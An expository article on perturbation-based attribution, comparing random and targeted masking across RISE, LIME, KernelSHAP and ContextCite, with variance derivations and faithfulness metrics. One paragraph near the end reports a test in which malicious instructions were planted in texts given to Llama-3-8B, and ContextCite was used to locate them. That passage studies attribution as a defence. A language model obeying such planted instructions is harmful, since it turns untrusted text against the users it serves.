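# Random and targeted interventions in perturbation-based attribution: query cost and explanation quality

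## Masking an input as a causal experiment

Perturbation-based attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. An experimenter hides or replaces parts of the input, runs the model again, and gives each part a score, called its attribution, based on how the output changed. In one of the earliest versions, the occlusion method that Zeiler and Fergus published in 2014, the experimenter covers patches of a photograph with a grey square and records how far the classifier's score falls.

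Several of the best-known methods, including LIME, RISE and KernelSHAP, randomly choose which parts of an input to hide. Others choose them deliberately, by following a plan made in advance, using the results of earlier runs, or searching for the parts with the largest effect. The choice affects computing time, because every run of the model takes time and the number of ways to hide parts of an input doubles with each part added. It also affects what the scores mean, which has caused much confusion when researchers compare methods.

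### The set-up

Let $f$ be a trained model that returns a single number. For a classifier, the number is usually the score of one class. A language model returns text, so the experimenter has to choose a number. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses the summed log-probability that the model assigns to the tokens (word pieces) in a fixed stretch of its own earlier response. The experimenter then cuts the input $x$ into $d$ parts, such as image patches, words, sentences or table columns.

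A mask $z$ is a list of $d$ zeros and ones. A one keeps the part; a zero puts a replacement value $b$ in its place. Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, write the masked input as

$$x(z) = z \odot x + (1-z) \odot b,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. One run of the model on $x(z)$ is a query, its answer is $v(z) = f(x(z))$, and the query budget $T$ is the number of runs the experimenter can afford. If the model is a black box, everything the experimenter learns about it is a list of $T$ masks with their answers. A photograph cut into a 14-by-14 grid has 196 parts and about $10^{59}$ possible masks, so any real budget covers a vanishing share of them.

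The replacement value determines what it means to hide an input. Common choices are zeros, grey or blurred pixels, the average value in the data, a special mask token, or a random draw from other examples. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, one can also block all attention to a token. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) shows that this affects the rest of the text in the same way as deleting the token while keeping the other tokens' positions unchanged. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for a mask token when that token appeared throughout the model's training, as it does for diffusion language models, because the token then means "no information here" to the model. Zeros have no such meaning for an ordinary language model, and the masked input may be unlike anything in its training data.

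If the replacement value is poor, attribution can fail no matter how many masks are queried or how they are chosen. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, give the example of a model that outputs 1 when $x_1 - x_2$ exceeds 1, and 0 otherwise, and that ignores $x_3$. Take the input $(1,1,1)$ and replace hidden parts with 0. Under all eight masks, $x_1 - x_2$ is $-1$, 0 or 1, so the output is always 0 and all three parts score zero, although the model uses the first two.

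### Effects on the output and effects in the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl defines an intervention as setting a variable to a value from outside, so that it no longer depends on whatever normally determines it. He writes this as $do(X = x)$ to distinguish it from observing that $X$ equals $x$. For example, people who carry umbrellas are more likely to get rained on, but handing out umbrellas does not cause rain.

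Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, apply the idea to models by distinguishing an object's true features from the numbers entered into the algorithm, although the two normally coincide. The entered numbers cause the output, whatever the causal relations among the true features. Masking an input changes the entered numbers but not the object.

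The distinction affects the choice of replacement value. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree in the data, and the model returns the first, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. If the experimenter replaces a hidden $x_1$ with a value drawn from cases that share the visible $x_2$, then $x_2$ reveals $x_1$, and Janzing and colleagues calculate that the irrelevant second feature receives a score of 1/4 when $x_1=1$. If the experimenter instead draws the value from the overall distribution of $x_1$, regardless of $x_2$, the second feature correctly scores zero, since the model doesn't use it. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) tested both methods on a model of loan default. Hypothetical applicants who changed the features ranked highest by the second, interventional method lowered their predicted risk much more than those who followed the first.

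A feature can affect the model's output without affecting the real outcome. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, give the textbook example of ice-cream sales predicting drownings. Raising the sales figure in the input may raise the predicted drownings, but selling less ice cream would not prevent any. They prove that a feature's average effect on the model's output is non-zero if and only if the feature is a direct cause of the real outcome, under demanding conditions: the statistical dependencies in the data mirror the causal structure, the model reproduces the data's conditional probabilities exactly, no variables are unobserved, and no input is a consequence of the outcome. If a direct cause is missing from the data and no observed variable can stand in for it, the causal interpretation fails altogether.

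Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe replacing absent features with reference values as a hard intervention. They also warn that most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. This warning is right about causal claims about the world, but too strong as a description of a masked query, which is itself such an intervention.

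### What randomisation adds

The reasons that make randomised trials the surest way to establish a cause in medicine mostly do not apply to a model, so random masks need not give stronger causal evidence than chosen ones. In the standard framework, which *Ensemble Method for Estimating Individualized Treatment Effects* (2022) sets out, each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the treatment and one without, and researchers can never observe both. They have to compare different patients, and the comparison misleads if sicker patients tend to take the drug. A model with fixed parameters, however, can process the same input with and without a given part. The difference between the two outputs is that part's effect in that context.

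The experimenter sets the input in every query, however they choose the mask. A deterministic model returns the same output for a given mask whether it came from a coin toss, a fixed plan or a hill-climbing search. *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models* (2026), for instance, perturbs one image patch at a time, chooses none of them at random, and correctly writes each change with Pearl's $do$ operator.

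RISE and the method in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) both intervene on the input, since they overwrite its hidden parts and run the unchanged model. The paper nevertheless classifies RISE as perturbation and "not interventional", and its own method as strictly causal. RISE replaces the hidden parts with zeros, while the paper's method replaces them with draws from background data. This difference changes the quantity under study, as Aghilar and colleagues say of the background distribution, but not whether the method is an intervention.

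Randomisation matters once the experimenter pools many queries. If the masks that hide part 1 also tend to hide part 2, comparing the average answer over masks that keep part 1 with the average over masks that hide it attributes the effect of both to part 1. Random masking removes this problem by drawing each mask from a fixed probability distribution, for example by keeping every part with probability $p$, independently of the other parts and of the model's answers. By construction, random masks meet the three general conditions under which *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) states that an association equals a causal effect: the assignment is random, the observed outcome is the one that belongs to the assigned value, and every value of interest has a chance of being assigned.

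Masks can also be balanced without randomization, by testing every combination of masked and unmasked parts. *Data-Adaptive Rerandomization for 2K Factorial Designs* (2026) describes this classical design for experiments with $K$ two-level factors, in which each effect is a contrast between averages over all $2^K$ combinations. With ten parts, this takes 1,024 queries and leaves no sampling error, but with 196 parts the number of queries makes it infeasible.

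What chance adds beyond balance is a simple account of the error. *Covariate adjustment in randomization-based causal inference for 2K factorial designs* (2016) makes the point for ordinary experiments: the only randomness in the estimate comes from the assignment, whose distribution the experimenter knows. No assumption about the shape of the model is necessary. Aghilar and colleagues give the standard bounds for a fixed mask with $K$ independent random replacements, and the same arithmetic covers $K$ independent random masks. The sample average is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over repetitions. Its variance is $\sigma^2/K$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single answer, and it misses the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most

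$$2\exp\!\left(-2K\varepsilon^2/B^2\right),$$

where $B$ is the range of possible answers. For an output between 0 and 1, 738 independent queries bring one such average within 0.05 of its true value with 95% probability, however many parts the input has.

This formula applies less well to targeted masks, to a degree that depends on how they are chosen. When each mask depends on the model's earlier outputs, the queries are no longer independent and a plain average of the results can be biased, so the experimenter needs a correction or a different bound. If a search returns one mask and the model is deterministic, that mask's effect needs no error bar because it is measured directly, but an untried mask might have done better.

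Random and targeted masks both remove a word's content and disturb the text, and the output may react to the disturbance. *Compared to What?* (2026) therefore recommends a control with harmless edits, such as rewordings that preserve the meaning. If these edits change the output as much as the change under study does, experimenters cannot attribute the effect to the content.

### What the methods estimate

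A part $i$ has a separate effect in each context, meaning each set $S$ of other parts that remain visible. This effect is $\Delta_i(S) = v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$, where $v(S)$ is the model's answer when the mask keeps only the parts in $S$. For an input with $d$ parts, an attribution method must reduce the $2^{d-1}$ effects of each part to one score, or to a decision about which parts belong in a set. Its rule for doing this defines its target quantity, the effect that the attribution is meant to estimate. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) classified more than two dozen methods by this rule, by how they remove features and by which model behaviour they measure.

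The *leave-one-out effect* is $\Delta_i$ measured in a single context, with all other parts of the input in place. It requires $d+1$ queries. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that its main weakness is that it misses effects that several parts produce only together.

The *average effect over random contexts* is the mean of $\Delta_i(S)$ over contexts $S$ drawn from a fixed distribution. If parts are masked independently of one another, it equals the average answer when part $i$ is visible minus the average answer when it is hidden, so every query contributes to the estimate for every part.

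The *Shapley value* comes from the theory of cooperative games. Add the parts one by one in a random order and record how much the output changes when part $i$ arrives; its average over all orders is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{1}{d\binom{d-1}{|S|}}\,\Delta_i(S).$$

The Shapley value gives each context size the same total weight, whereas contexts drawn by fair coin tosses mostly leave about half of the other parts visible. The Shapley values of all parts add up to the original output minus the output with everything hidden.

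The *smallest sufficient set* is the smallest group of parts that preserves the output when everything else is hidden, and the *smallest necessary set* is the smallest group whose removal changes it. Which sets qualify also depends on the values that replace the hidden parts. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) distinguishes sets that suffice against one fixed replacement, with high probability against random replacements, and against the worst replacement an adversary can find within a given range.

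An invented example shows how much these quantities can differ. A classifier outputs 1 for "negative" if a review contains "dreadful" or contains both "not" and "recommended", and 0 otherwise. The input is the review "Dreadful, not recommended", and hiding a word means deleting it.

| Target quantity | "dreadful" | "not" | "recommended" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average effect, each word kept with probability 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
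| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Smallest sufficient set | in | out | out |
| Smallest necessary set | in | one of these two | one of these two |

Leave-one-out detects no effect for any word, because the remaining words always produce the same verdict. Every row is correct, but each measures something different about the same eight outputs. Aghilar and colleagues would keep more of the detail by recording a part's effect in its worst context, its best context and the empty one. By their definitions, "dreadful" is purely redundant in this example, while "not" and "recommended" are purely synergistic (each contributes only when the other is present).

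Averaging over contexts can miss effects that leave-one-out detects. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two parts is present (the exclusive-or function). When both are present, the output is 0, and hiding either one raises it to 1, so leave-one-out detects an effect for each part. When the other part is already hidden, hiding the remaining one lowers the output from 1 to 0. If the other part is equally likely to be present or hidden, the two changes cancel on average, and both parts score zero. Their Shapley values are also zero.

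Such disagreements occur in practice. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who predicts daily bicycle rentals from 12 features and ranks the features both by shuffling each one's values in the finished model and by refitting the model without it. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the records began are among the top six in both rankings, but in a different order. Shuffling measures how much the existing model relies on a feature, whereas refitting measures how well a new model could predict without it. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and they call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed". The question is well-posed, however,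 when two methods have the same target quantity, replacement value and model. They ought to agree, and if they do not, at least one has a large error. Raskutti and colleagues sensibly conclude that benchmarks should compare methods with each other only if they are known to have the same target.

### Three kinds of targeting

A targeted intervention is a mask that the experimenter chooses for a purpose. The term covers three quite different procedures.

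| Procedure | What it uses to choose masks | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed design | The number of parts and an assumption about how they combine; no answers from the model | A score for every part, from planned contrasts or a regression |
| Adaptive sampling | The answers to earlier queries | Scores or a set of important parts, with queries concentrated where doubt remains |
| Mask search | Answers or gradients, measured against a goal such as the largest drop in output | One mask, and so a set of parts, often with no separate score for each |

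Leave-one-out is the simplest fixed design. Adaptive sampling can estimate the same quantity as random masking and is designed to use fewer queries. Mask search usually looks for an extreme instead of an average, so when it is compared with random masking, the two methods usually differ in what they measure as well as in the number of queries they use.

### Measuring the quality of an explanation

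Faithfulness usually means how well an explanation predicts what the model does on masked inputs. Researchers measure it in several ways, most of which favour a particular target quantity.

A *deletion curve* plots the output as parts are hidden one by one, from highest score to lowest, and a small area under the curve is good. An *insertion curve* starts from the fully hidden input and restores the highest-scoring parts first, so a large area is good. Rankings do well on both measures when their first few parts form necessary or sufficient sets, and a mask search optimises for such sets directly. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) points out that scores from random masks can be evaluated with an insertion test but are not calculated to do well on it. In the review example, leave-one-out gives all three words the same score, so its deletion order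 is arbitrary, and with an unlucky order the verdict does not change until the last word is hidden.

*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* test one group of top-ranked parts instead of a whole ordering. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when the group is hidden, and should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only the group remains, and should be small. The word "dreadful" alone has a perfect sufficiency of 0 and the worst possible comprehensiveness, also 0. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses two similar measures, scaled by the full effect. The first is the share of an effect that disappears when the experimenter masks certain positions. The second is the share that returns when the experimenter copies them into an input that lacked the evidence. This second share can exceed one, and the score does not penalise the excess.

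Masking tests need a control, because hiding almost any part of the input changes the output a little. *XU-RS* (2026) uses random masks as the control, subtracting the average effect of hiding 20 randomly chosen tokens from the effect of hiding the top-ranked one.

*R-squared on unseen masks* measures how well an attribution predicts the model's outputs on new masks. The prediction for each mask is the sum of the visible parts' scores plus a constant, and R-squared is the share of the variance in the outputs that these predictions account for. The result depends on how the new masks are sampled. If each part is visible independently with probability 1/2, the best additive prediction uses the average effects over random contexts as its coefficients, so no other attribution can score higher. With the constant refitted for each attribution, the review example gives an R-squared of 0.73 for the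 average effects, 0.71 for the Shapley values and 0 for leave-one-out. Shapley values are the best additive fit under a different weighting, reproduced by Janzing and colleagues, that emphasizes nearly empty and nearly full masks.

*Recovery of known relevant parts* can be measured only when the relevant inputs are known, as in a synthetic model where the researcher planted them. Karakaya and Ercetin use the strictest version, the probability that the recovered set differs at all from the true one. If the true set lists everything the model uses, the measure favours averages taken over contexts and penalises a smallest sufficient set, which omits substitutes by design. For photographs and medical scans, researchers often use a region marked by a human instead, so the score depends as much on whether the model uses the region a person would as on whether the explanation is faithful. The two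 criteria can disagree. On chest X-rays, Aghilar and colleagues improved the deletion area to 0.269, from 0.332 for the gradient-based method GradCAM, but only matched GradCAM at pointing to the marked region and did slightly worse on overlap with it.

*Agreement between repeated runs* compares the scores or top-ranked parts from different random seeds. Low agreement reliably indicates a problem, and Karakaya and Ercetin attribute much of the known instability of LIME and KernelSHAP to query budgets too small for the amount of detail requested. High agreement is little evidence that the scores are right, because leave-one-out on a deterministic model gives the same scores every time, even when it gives all three words of the review a score of zero.

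## Random masking and the sources of its error

Random-masking methods work in two stages. The experimenter first draws masks from a fixed distribution and runs the model on each masked input, then converts the masks and outputs into scores by averaging or regression. The well-known methods RISE, LIME, KernelSHAP and ContextCite differ at both stages. The conversion causes much of the error that seems to come from the random draw, and a different calculation on the same outputs would remove that error.

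### How RISE averages its masks

RISE stands for Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make a heat map for an image classifier in four steps:

1. Draw a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones, with equal probability for each.
2. Enlarge the grid by smooth interpolation to 256 by 256 pixels, then cut out a window the size of the photograph, 224 by 224, at a random position.
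3. Multiply the photograph by this mask, which dims the hidden areas to black, and record the classifier's score for the class in question.
4. Repeat with $N$ masks, add up the masks, each multiplied by its score, and divide by the number of masks that should keep each pixel on average.

For a part $i$ that each mask keeps with probability $p$, the formula is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{Np}\sum_{n=1}^{N} v(z^{(n)})\, z_i^{(n)}.$$

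Petsiuk and colleagues settled on the number of masks by trial: 4,000 for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two standard image classifiers.

*Explaining by Removing* shows that, apart from the smoothing, this formula estimates the model's mean output over the masks that keep part $i$. A RISE score therefore doesn't measure the part's effect on the output. If the output averages 0.5 over random masks, a patch of sky that the model ignores also scores 0.5, so only the differences between scores within a map are informative. To estimate a part's effect, the experimenter has to subtract the mean output over the masks that hide the part from its score.

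### The error of an average

This difference in means is the simplest estimator for random masks, and its error is easy to derive. Suppose that the output is a sum of separate effects plus noise,

$$v(z) = a_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} a_j z_j + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has variance $s^2$. The noise may be real, if the model's output has a random element. In a deterministic model it stands for interactions between the parts, which a sum of separate effects leaves out. Each mask keeps each part with probability 1/2.

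A coin toss $z_j$ has variance 1/4, so part $j$ adds $a_j^2/4$ to the variance of the answers. Among the masks that keep part $i$, the answers therefore vary by $\sum_{j\neq i} a_j^2/4 + s^2$, and they vary by the same amount among the masks that hide it. Each group contains about $N/2$ masks, so the variance of each group's mean is this figure divided by $N/2$. The variances of the two means add up:

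$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat a_i) \approx \frac{\sum_{j\neq i} a_j^2 + 4s^2}{N}.$$

The sum over the other parts remains even if the model is deterministic and additive, because those parts are also masked at random and, in any finite sample, are visible slightly more often in one group than in the other.

Suppose an image has 50 regions, of which five add 0.2 each to the output and the other 45 add nothing, with no noise. The output is 0 with everything hidden and 1 with everything visible. For an irrelevant region, the squared effects of the other regions sum to $5 \times 0.04 = 0.2$, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.2/N}$. This is about 0.045 at 100 masks and 0.007 at 4,000. Halving the error requires four times as many masks.

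One hundred masks are usually enough to rank the five relevant regions first. By a normal approximation, the chance that any irrelevant region outranks a relevant one is at most about 10%. The sizes of the effects are much less certain, since a 95% interval around the true value of 0.2 runs from about 0.12 to 0.28.

The derivation also explains RISE's coarse grid. Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for not masking pixels independently: slight changes to pixel values can cause large swings in the classifier's score, and a larger space of possible masks requires more samples. Masking smaller regions does require more samples, but the reason is that each region has a smaller effect; the number of possible masks does not appear in the variance. Splitting every region into $m$ equal pieces gives each piece $1/m$ of the effect, while the standard error falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{m}$.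 The same relative precision then takes $m$ times as many masks. One cell of RISE's grid covers 32 by 32 pixels, so masking single pixels would require about a thousand times as many queries, even for an additive model.

The choice of $p$ matters less. For general $p$, the term $4s^2$ becomes $s^2/(p(1-p))$, which is smallest at $p=1/2$ and nearly three times as large at $p=0.9$. The contribution of the other parts does not depend on $p$.

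RISE's own formula wastes more queries because it divides by the expected number of masks that keep a region, $Np$, instead of the actual number. In the 50-region example, the mean output is 0.5 and its variance is 0.05. For an irrelevant region, RISE's score has variance $0.35/N$. Dividing by the actual number of masks that kept the region lowers this to $0.10/N$. The difference comes entirely from counting error. A region that happened to stay visible in 52 masks out of 100 instead of 50 gets a score 4% too high, so even a model that returned 0.5 for every input would produce a speckled map.

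Under either divisor, part of the variance is common to all regions and only raises or lowers the whole map. Without this part, the variance is $0.30/N$ for RISE's divisor and $0.05/N$ for the actual count, so in this example RISE's formula requires six times as many masks to distinguish regions equally well. Petsiuk and colleagues attribute the background noise in some of their maps partly to sampling, and suggest choosing fewer masks more intelligently. Dividing by the actual count would remove some of this noise without extra queries.

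| Calculation on the same answers | Expected score, relevant region | Expected score, irrelevant region | Standard error for an irrelevant region, 100 masks | The same, 4,000 masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE, dividing by the expected count | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.009 |
| RISE, dividing by the actual count | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.005 |
| Difference in means | 0.2 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.007 |
| Least-squares regression | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

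### Regression on the same answers

The last row is zero because regression estimates all the effects together. The example has 51 unknowns, the 50 effects and the constant $a_0$, and each query supplies one linear equation. Any 51 masks whose equations are linearly independent determine the effects exactly, and 51 masks drawn by coin toss almost always meet this condition. Averaging over 4,000 masks still leaves an error that regression on 51 of them would avoid, so much of the need for queries comes from the averaging rather than the randomness.

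With noise or interactions, regression needs more masks than the coefficients it fits. Its variance for one effect is roughly $4s^2/(N-d-1)$, which, unlike the variance of the difference in means, has no term for the other parts. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, regression on 100 masks gives a standard error of about 0.014, against 0.046 for the difference in means. But with only 51 masks, the regression would fit the noise exactly, and the scores could be far from the true effects.

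LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is the best-known regression method. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, counted more than 21,000 papers that cited it by January 2025. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, choose at random how many parts to keep, with every number equally likely, and then which ones. Knab and colleagues describe a version for images that switches each region on or off independently, so the mask distribution can differ between implementations. The method then looks for a linear function $g$ that makes

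$$\sum_{n} \pi(z^{(n)})\left(v(z^{(n)}) - g(z^{(n)})\right)^2, \qquad \pi(z) = e^{-D(z)^2/\sigma^2},$$

as small as possible. $D$ is the distance between the masked and the original input, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep explanations short, Ribeiro and colleagues allow only $K$ non-zero scores. They select the $K$ parts with Lasso, a form of regression that penalizes the absolute size of the scores and so sets many of them to exactly zero, and then refit those parts by least squares.

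They used 5,000 masks in a timing test and 15,000 in their simulated experiments. Petsiuk and colleagues ran LIME with 1,000, the setting in its code. On ResNet50, RISE had a deletion area of 0.108 against LIME's 0.122 (lower is better) and an insertion area of 0.727 against 0.694 (higher is better). But RISE used eight times as many queries, so the result does not show which method performs better with the same number of queries.

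Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models where they knew which words each prediction depended on. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction depended on more than ten words, then counted how many of these words each explanation found. LIME found more than 90% on average. A procedure that removed words one at a time did much worse on the decision trees, because removing one word often left the output unchanged, as in the review "Dreadful, not recommended".

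"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes the method as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it gives distant samples less weight. Weighting can help if the model is closer to additive near the original input, but it also discards information. If an input has 50 parts and the weight falls by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) for every ten hidden, a weighted average over 5,000 masks is about as precise as an equally weighted average over 2,000.

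The weights also change what the regression estimates. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, use the example of a sickness score that is 5 if a patient has only a fever or only a cough, 2 with both, and 0 with neither. For a patient with both, the Shapley value of each symptom is 1. A LIME-style regression that weights the empty and the full mask equally also gives 1. As the kernel narrows, the empty mask gets less weight, and the regression's value for each symptom moves towards $-3$, the leave-one-out effect. Sampling more masks does not remove this difference from the Shapley value.

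Lundberg and Lee's own method, KernelSHAP, replaces LIME's weights with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|z|}\,|z|\,(d-|z|)},$$

where $|z|$ is the number of parts that the mask keeps. They proved that an unpenalized regression over all $2^d$ masks then returns the exact Shapley values. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for R and Python, traces the result back to work by Charnes and colleagues in 1988. Other weights give other target quantities, as *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out. The formula is infinite for the empty and the full mask, which forces the scores to have the same total as the Shapley values. Software either builds this constraint into the regression or substitutes a very large number, such as a million.

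With more than a few parts, the experimenter can query only a sample of the masks. The *shapr* package always includes the empty and the full mask and draws the others with probability proportional to $\pi(z)$. With 50 parts, about 23% of these draws keep either a single part or all but one, whereas tossing a coin for each part practically never produces such masks. A likely mask can be drawn several times. The repeats add no information if the model is deterministic, but they add random error if the regression weights each mask by how often it was drawn. The package instead calculates each mask's weight from the formula, adjusted for the chance of drawing that mask at least once.

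KernelSHAP uses every answer to estimate all the Shapley values, which *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) names as its main efficiency advantage. The older method, Shapley sampling, runs a separate simulation for each part. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 queries to explain a classifier of handwritten digits, but they do not recommend a number. The documentation for RAPIDS, a collection of GPU software, gives a default of $2d + 2{,}048$, and the SHAP library's documentation gives the same default for its sampling explainer. For 50 parts, this comes to 2,148 queries. An additive model would need only 51, so nearly all of the queries serve to average out interactions.

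### Fewer masks than parts

Ordinary regression cannot work with fewer masks than unknowns, because infinitely many sets of scores then fit the answers perfectly. ContextCite gets round this limit by assuming that only a few parts matter. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use it to find which sentences in a supplied text led a language model to write a particular statement. The method has four steps:

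1. Remove each sentence of the supplied text with probability 1/2, independently of the others.
2. Compute the probability $f$ that the model would write the same statement after the shortened text.
3. Convert this probability to log-odds, $\log\frac{f}{1-f}$.
4. After $N$ such queries, fit a linear model to the log-odds with Lasso. Its coefficients are the scores.

Effects on a probability cannot keep adding up, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1, whereas log-odds have no limits. Converting probabilities to log-odds also changes which effects count as large. A fall in probability from 0.99 to 0.90 is a fall of 2.4 in log-odds, about three times as large as a fall from 0.6 to 0.4.

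Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the assumption that few sentences matter, using Llama-3-8B on 1,000 news articles and 1,000 questions with Wikipedia pages. They removed one sentence at a time and called a sentence relevant if removing it at least doubled or halved the probability of the statement. Usually only a handful were relevant, even in long texts. With few masks, Lasso predicted the output on unseen masks more accurately than ordinary least squares did. In one example, 32 masks were enough to fit an accurate linear model for a text with 98 sentences.

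They cite a theorem that explains why. If $k$ of the $d$ sentences matter and the masks come from independent coin tosses, Lasso needs a number of masks proportional to $k \log d$. With $k$ fixed, lengthening the text from 50 sentences to 5,000 roughly doubles this number. Independent coin tosses help because they make it unlikely that two sentences appear and disappear together too often for Lasso to separate their effects.

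The penalty biases the scores towards zero, but only slightly at Cohen-Wang and colleagues' setting of 0.01. With balanced masks, it shrinks each nonzero score by about 0.04, while the four highest-scoring sentences in one of their examples had scores between 1.46 and 1.82. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same design, including the penalty, to score individual tokens.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried 32, 64, 128 and 256 masks on three collections, whose texts averaged between 32 and 166 sentences. Even with 32 masks, ContextCite's scores matched or outperformed those from attention weights, gradients and text similarity, and more masks improved them further. ContextCite also picked out more influential sentences than a version that used KernelSHAP's weights, especially with few masks. One likely reason is that KernelSHAP's weights favor masks that keep or remove nearly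 everything, and each of these tests only a few sentences. The two versions estimate different quantities, and the test measured only how far the statement's probability fell without the top-ranked sentences, so the comparison does not show that ContextCite estimates Shapley values better.

Researchers also planted malicious instructions in texts, so that they knew which sentence was responsible. In one test on Llama-3-8B, the attack succeeded in 91 cases, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first in 90 of them. This is the easiest kind of case for random masking, since a single part has a very large effect. ContextCite missed some attacks that changed the answer only subtly.

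ContextCite's main weakness is handling repeated information. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspect that a linear model fails if many sentences contain the same information, because the answer then changes only when all of them are removed. For example, suppose the output is 1 if at least one of $r$ identical sentences remains and 0 otherwise. With three copies, the best linear model explains 43% of the variance over masks that keep each sentence with probability 1/2, and each copy has an average effect of 1/4. With five copies, these fall to 16% and 1/16. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few masks to check how well the scores predict the model's answers, which would detect this failure. When they scored single words instead of sentences, predictions on random masks were less accurate, perhaps because more of the words matter and their effects depend more on one another.

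Deleting a sentence can also change the meaning of those that remain. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." If the second sentence is deleted, "he" refers to John. A coin-toss mask keeps the third sentence without the second a quarter of the time, so this change affects the scores at any sample size.

| Method | How it draws masks | How it calculates scores | Queries in the sources |
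|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | Coin toss for each cell of a 7-by-7 grid, then smoothing and a random shift | Average of the masks, weighted by the output | 4,000 or 8,000 |
| LIME | Random number of parts to keep, then random parts | Regression weighted towards the original input, with at most $K$ non-zero scores | 1,000 to 15,000 |
| KernelSHAP | In proportion to the Shapley weights, plus the empty and full masks | Regression whose scores must add up to the total change in output | $2d + 2{,}048$ by default |
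| ContextCite | Coin toss for each sentence | Lasso on the log-odds | 32 to 256 |

### Variation between runs

If a user explains the same output twice with different random masks, the scores will differ. Knab and colleagues list this as a known problem with LIME, along with its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and note that users may be unable to tell whether the explanation method or the model is unstable. If the model is deterministic, users can check by repeating the explanation on the same input, because any difference must come from the masks. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) also found sources of uncertainty in LIME that users should not overlook. Fixing the random seed makes the scores repeatable but does not remove the error.

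Lundberg and Lee measured the variation directly. They explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, one that used all ten of its features and one that used only three of 100. At each number of queries, they repeated the explanation 200 times and plotted the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles of one feature's score. KernelSHAP, with a version of Lasso, needed fewer queries than Shapley sampling to reach an accurate estimate. LIME's scores could differ considerably from the Shapley values, as expected from its different weights. The experiment covers only one feature of each tree, so it shows the pattern but gives little idea of how much scores vary in larger models.

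For a plain average, the variance formula predicts how fast the variation between runs should shrink as the number of masks grows. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$ times the standard error of one run. For an irrelevant region in the 50-region example, this standard deviation is 0.063 at 100 masks, 0.02 at 1,000 and 0.01 at 4,000.

Petsiuk and colleagues report much smaller variation. Over three runs, RISE's deletion area on ResNet50 was 0.1076 with a standard deviation of 0.0005, and its accuracy at pointing to the right object in one collection of photographs was 88.9% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. They take the low standard deviations for pointing as evidence that the method is robust to the choice of masks. But each score is an average over a whole collection of images, so errors in individual maps partly cancel out. A user looking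 at a single map needs to know how much that map would change with different masks, and some of the maps in the paper's appendix are visibly noisy.

*LEMON* (Qin, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a version of LIME for inputs that combine images, text and tables, measures stability by the rank correlation between repeated runs. This measure can be misleading when most parts are irrelevant. In the 50-region example, the order of the 45 irrelevant regions is due to chance, so even with enough masks that the five relevant regions always come first, the rank correlation between two sets of averages would be only about 0.27. The ordinary correlation between the scores, however, rises from about 0.65 at 100 masks to 0.99 at 4,000. The proportion of top-ranked parts that two runs have in common would also show the improvement, and is closer to what users care about.

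### What independent masks make possible

Random masking takes many queries, but the experimenter can run them all at the same time because no mask depends on an earlier answer. ContextCite with 32 masks uses about 32 times as much computation as writing the response did, but with enough hardware it need not take much longer than a single query. If the results are too noisy, the experimenter can draw more masks and pool them with the old ones.

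One set of queries can also explain several outputs. An image classifier returns scores for all its classes in each run, so the same masked images can show which regions support "sheep" and which support "cow". Petsiuk and colleagues made both maps for a photograph of a black sheep that ResNet50 misclassified as a cow. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use one set of shortened texts for every statement in a response, so explaining each statement after the first takes very little extra computation. By contrast, a mask chosen for its effect on one output may be uninformative about another.

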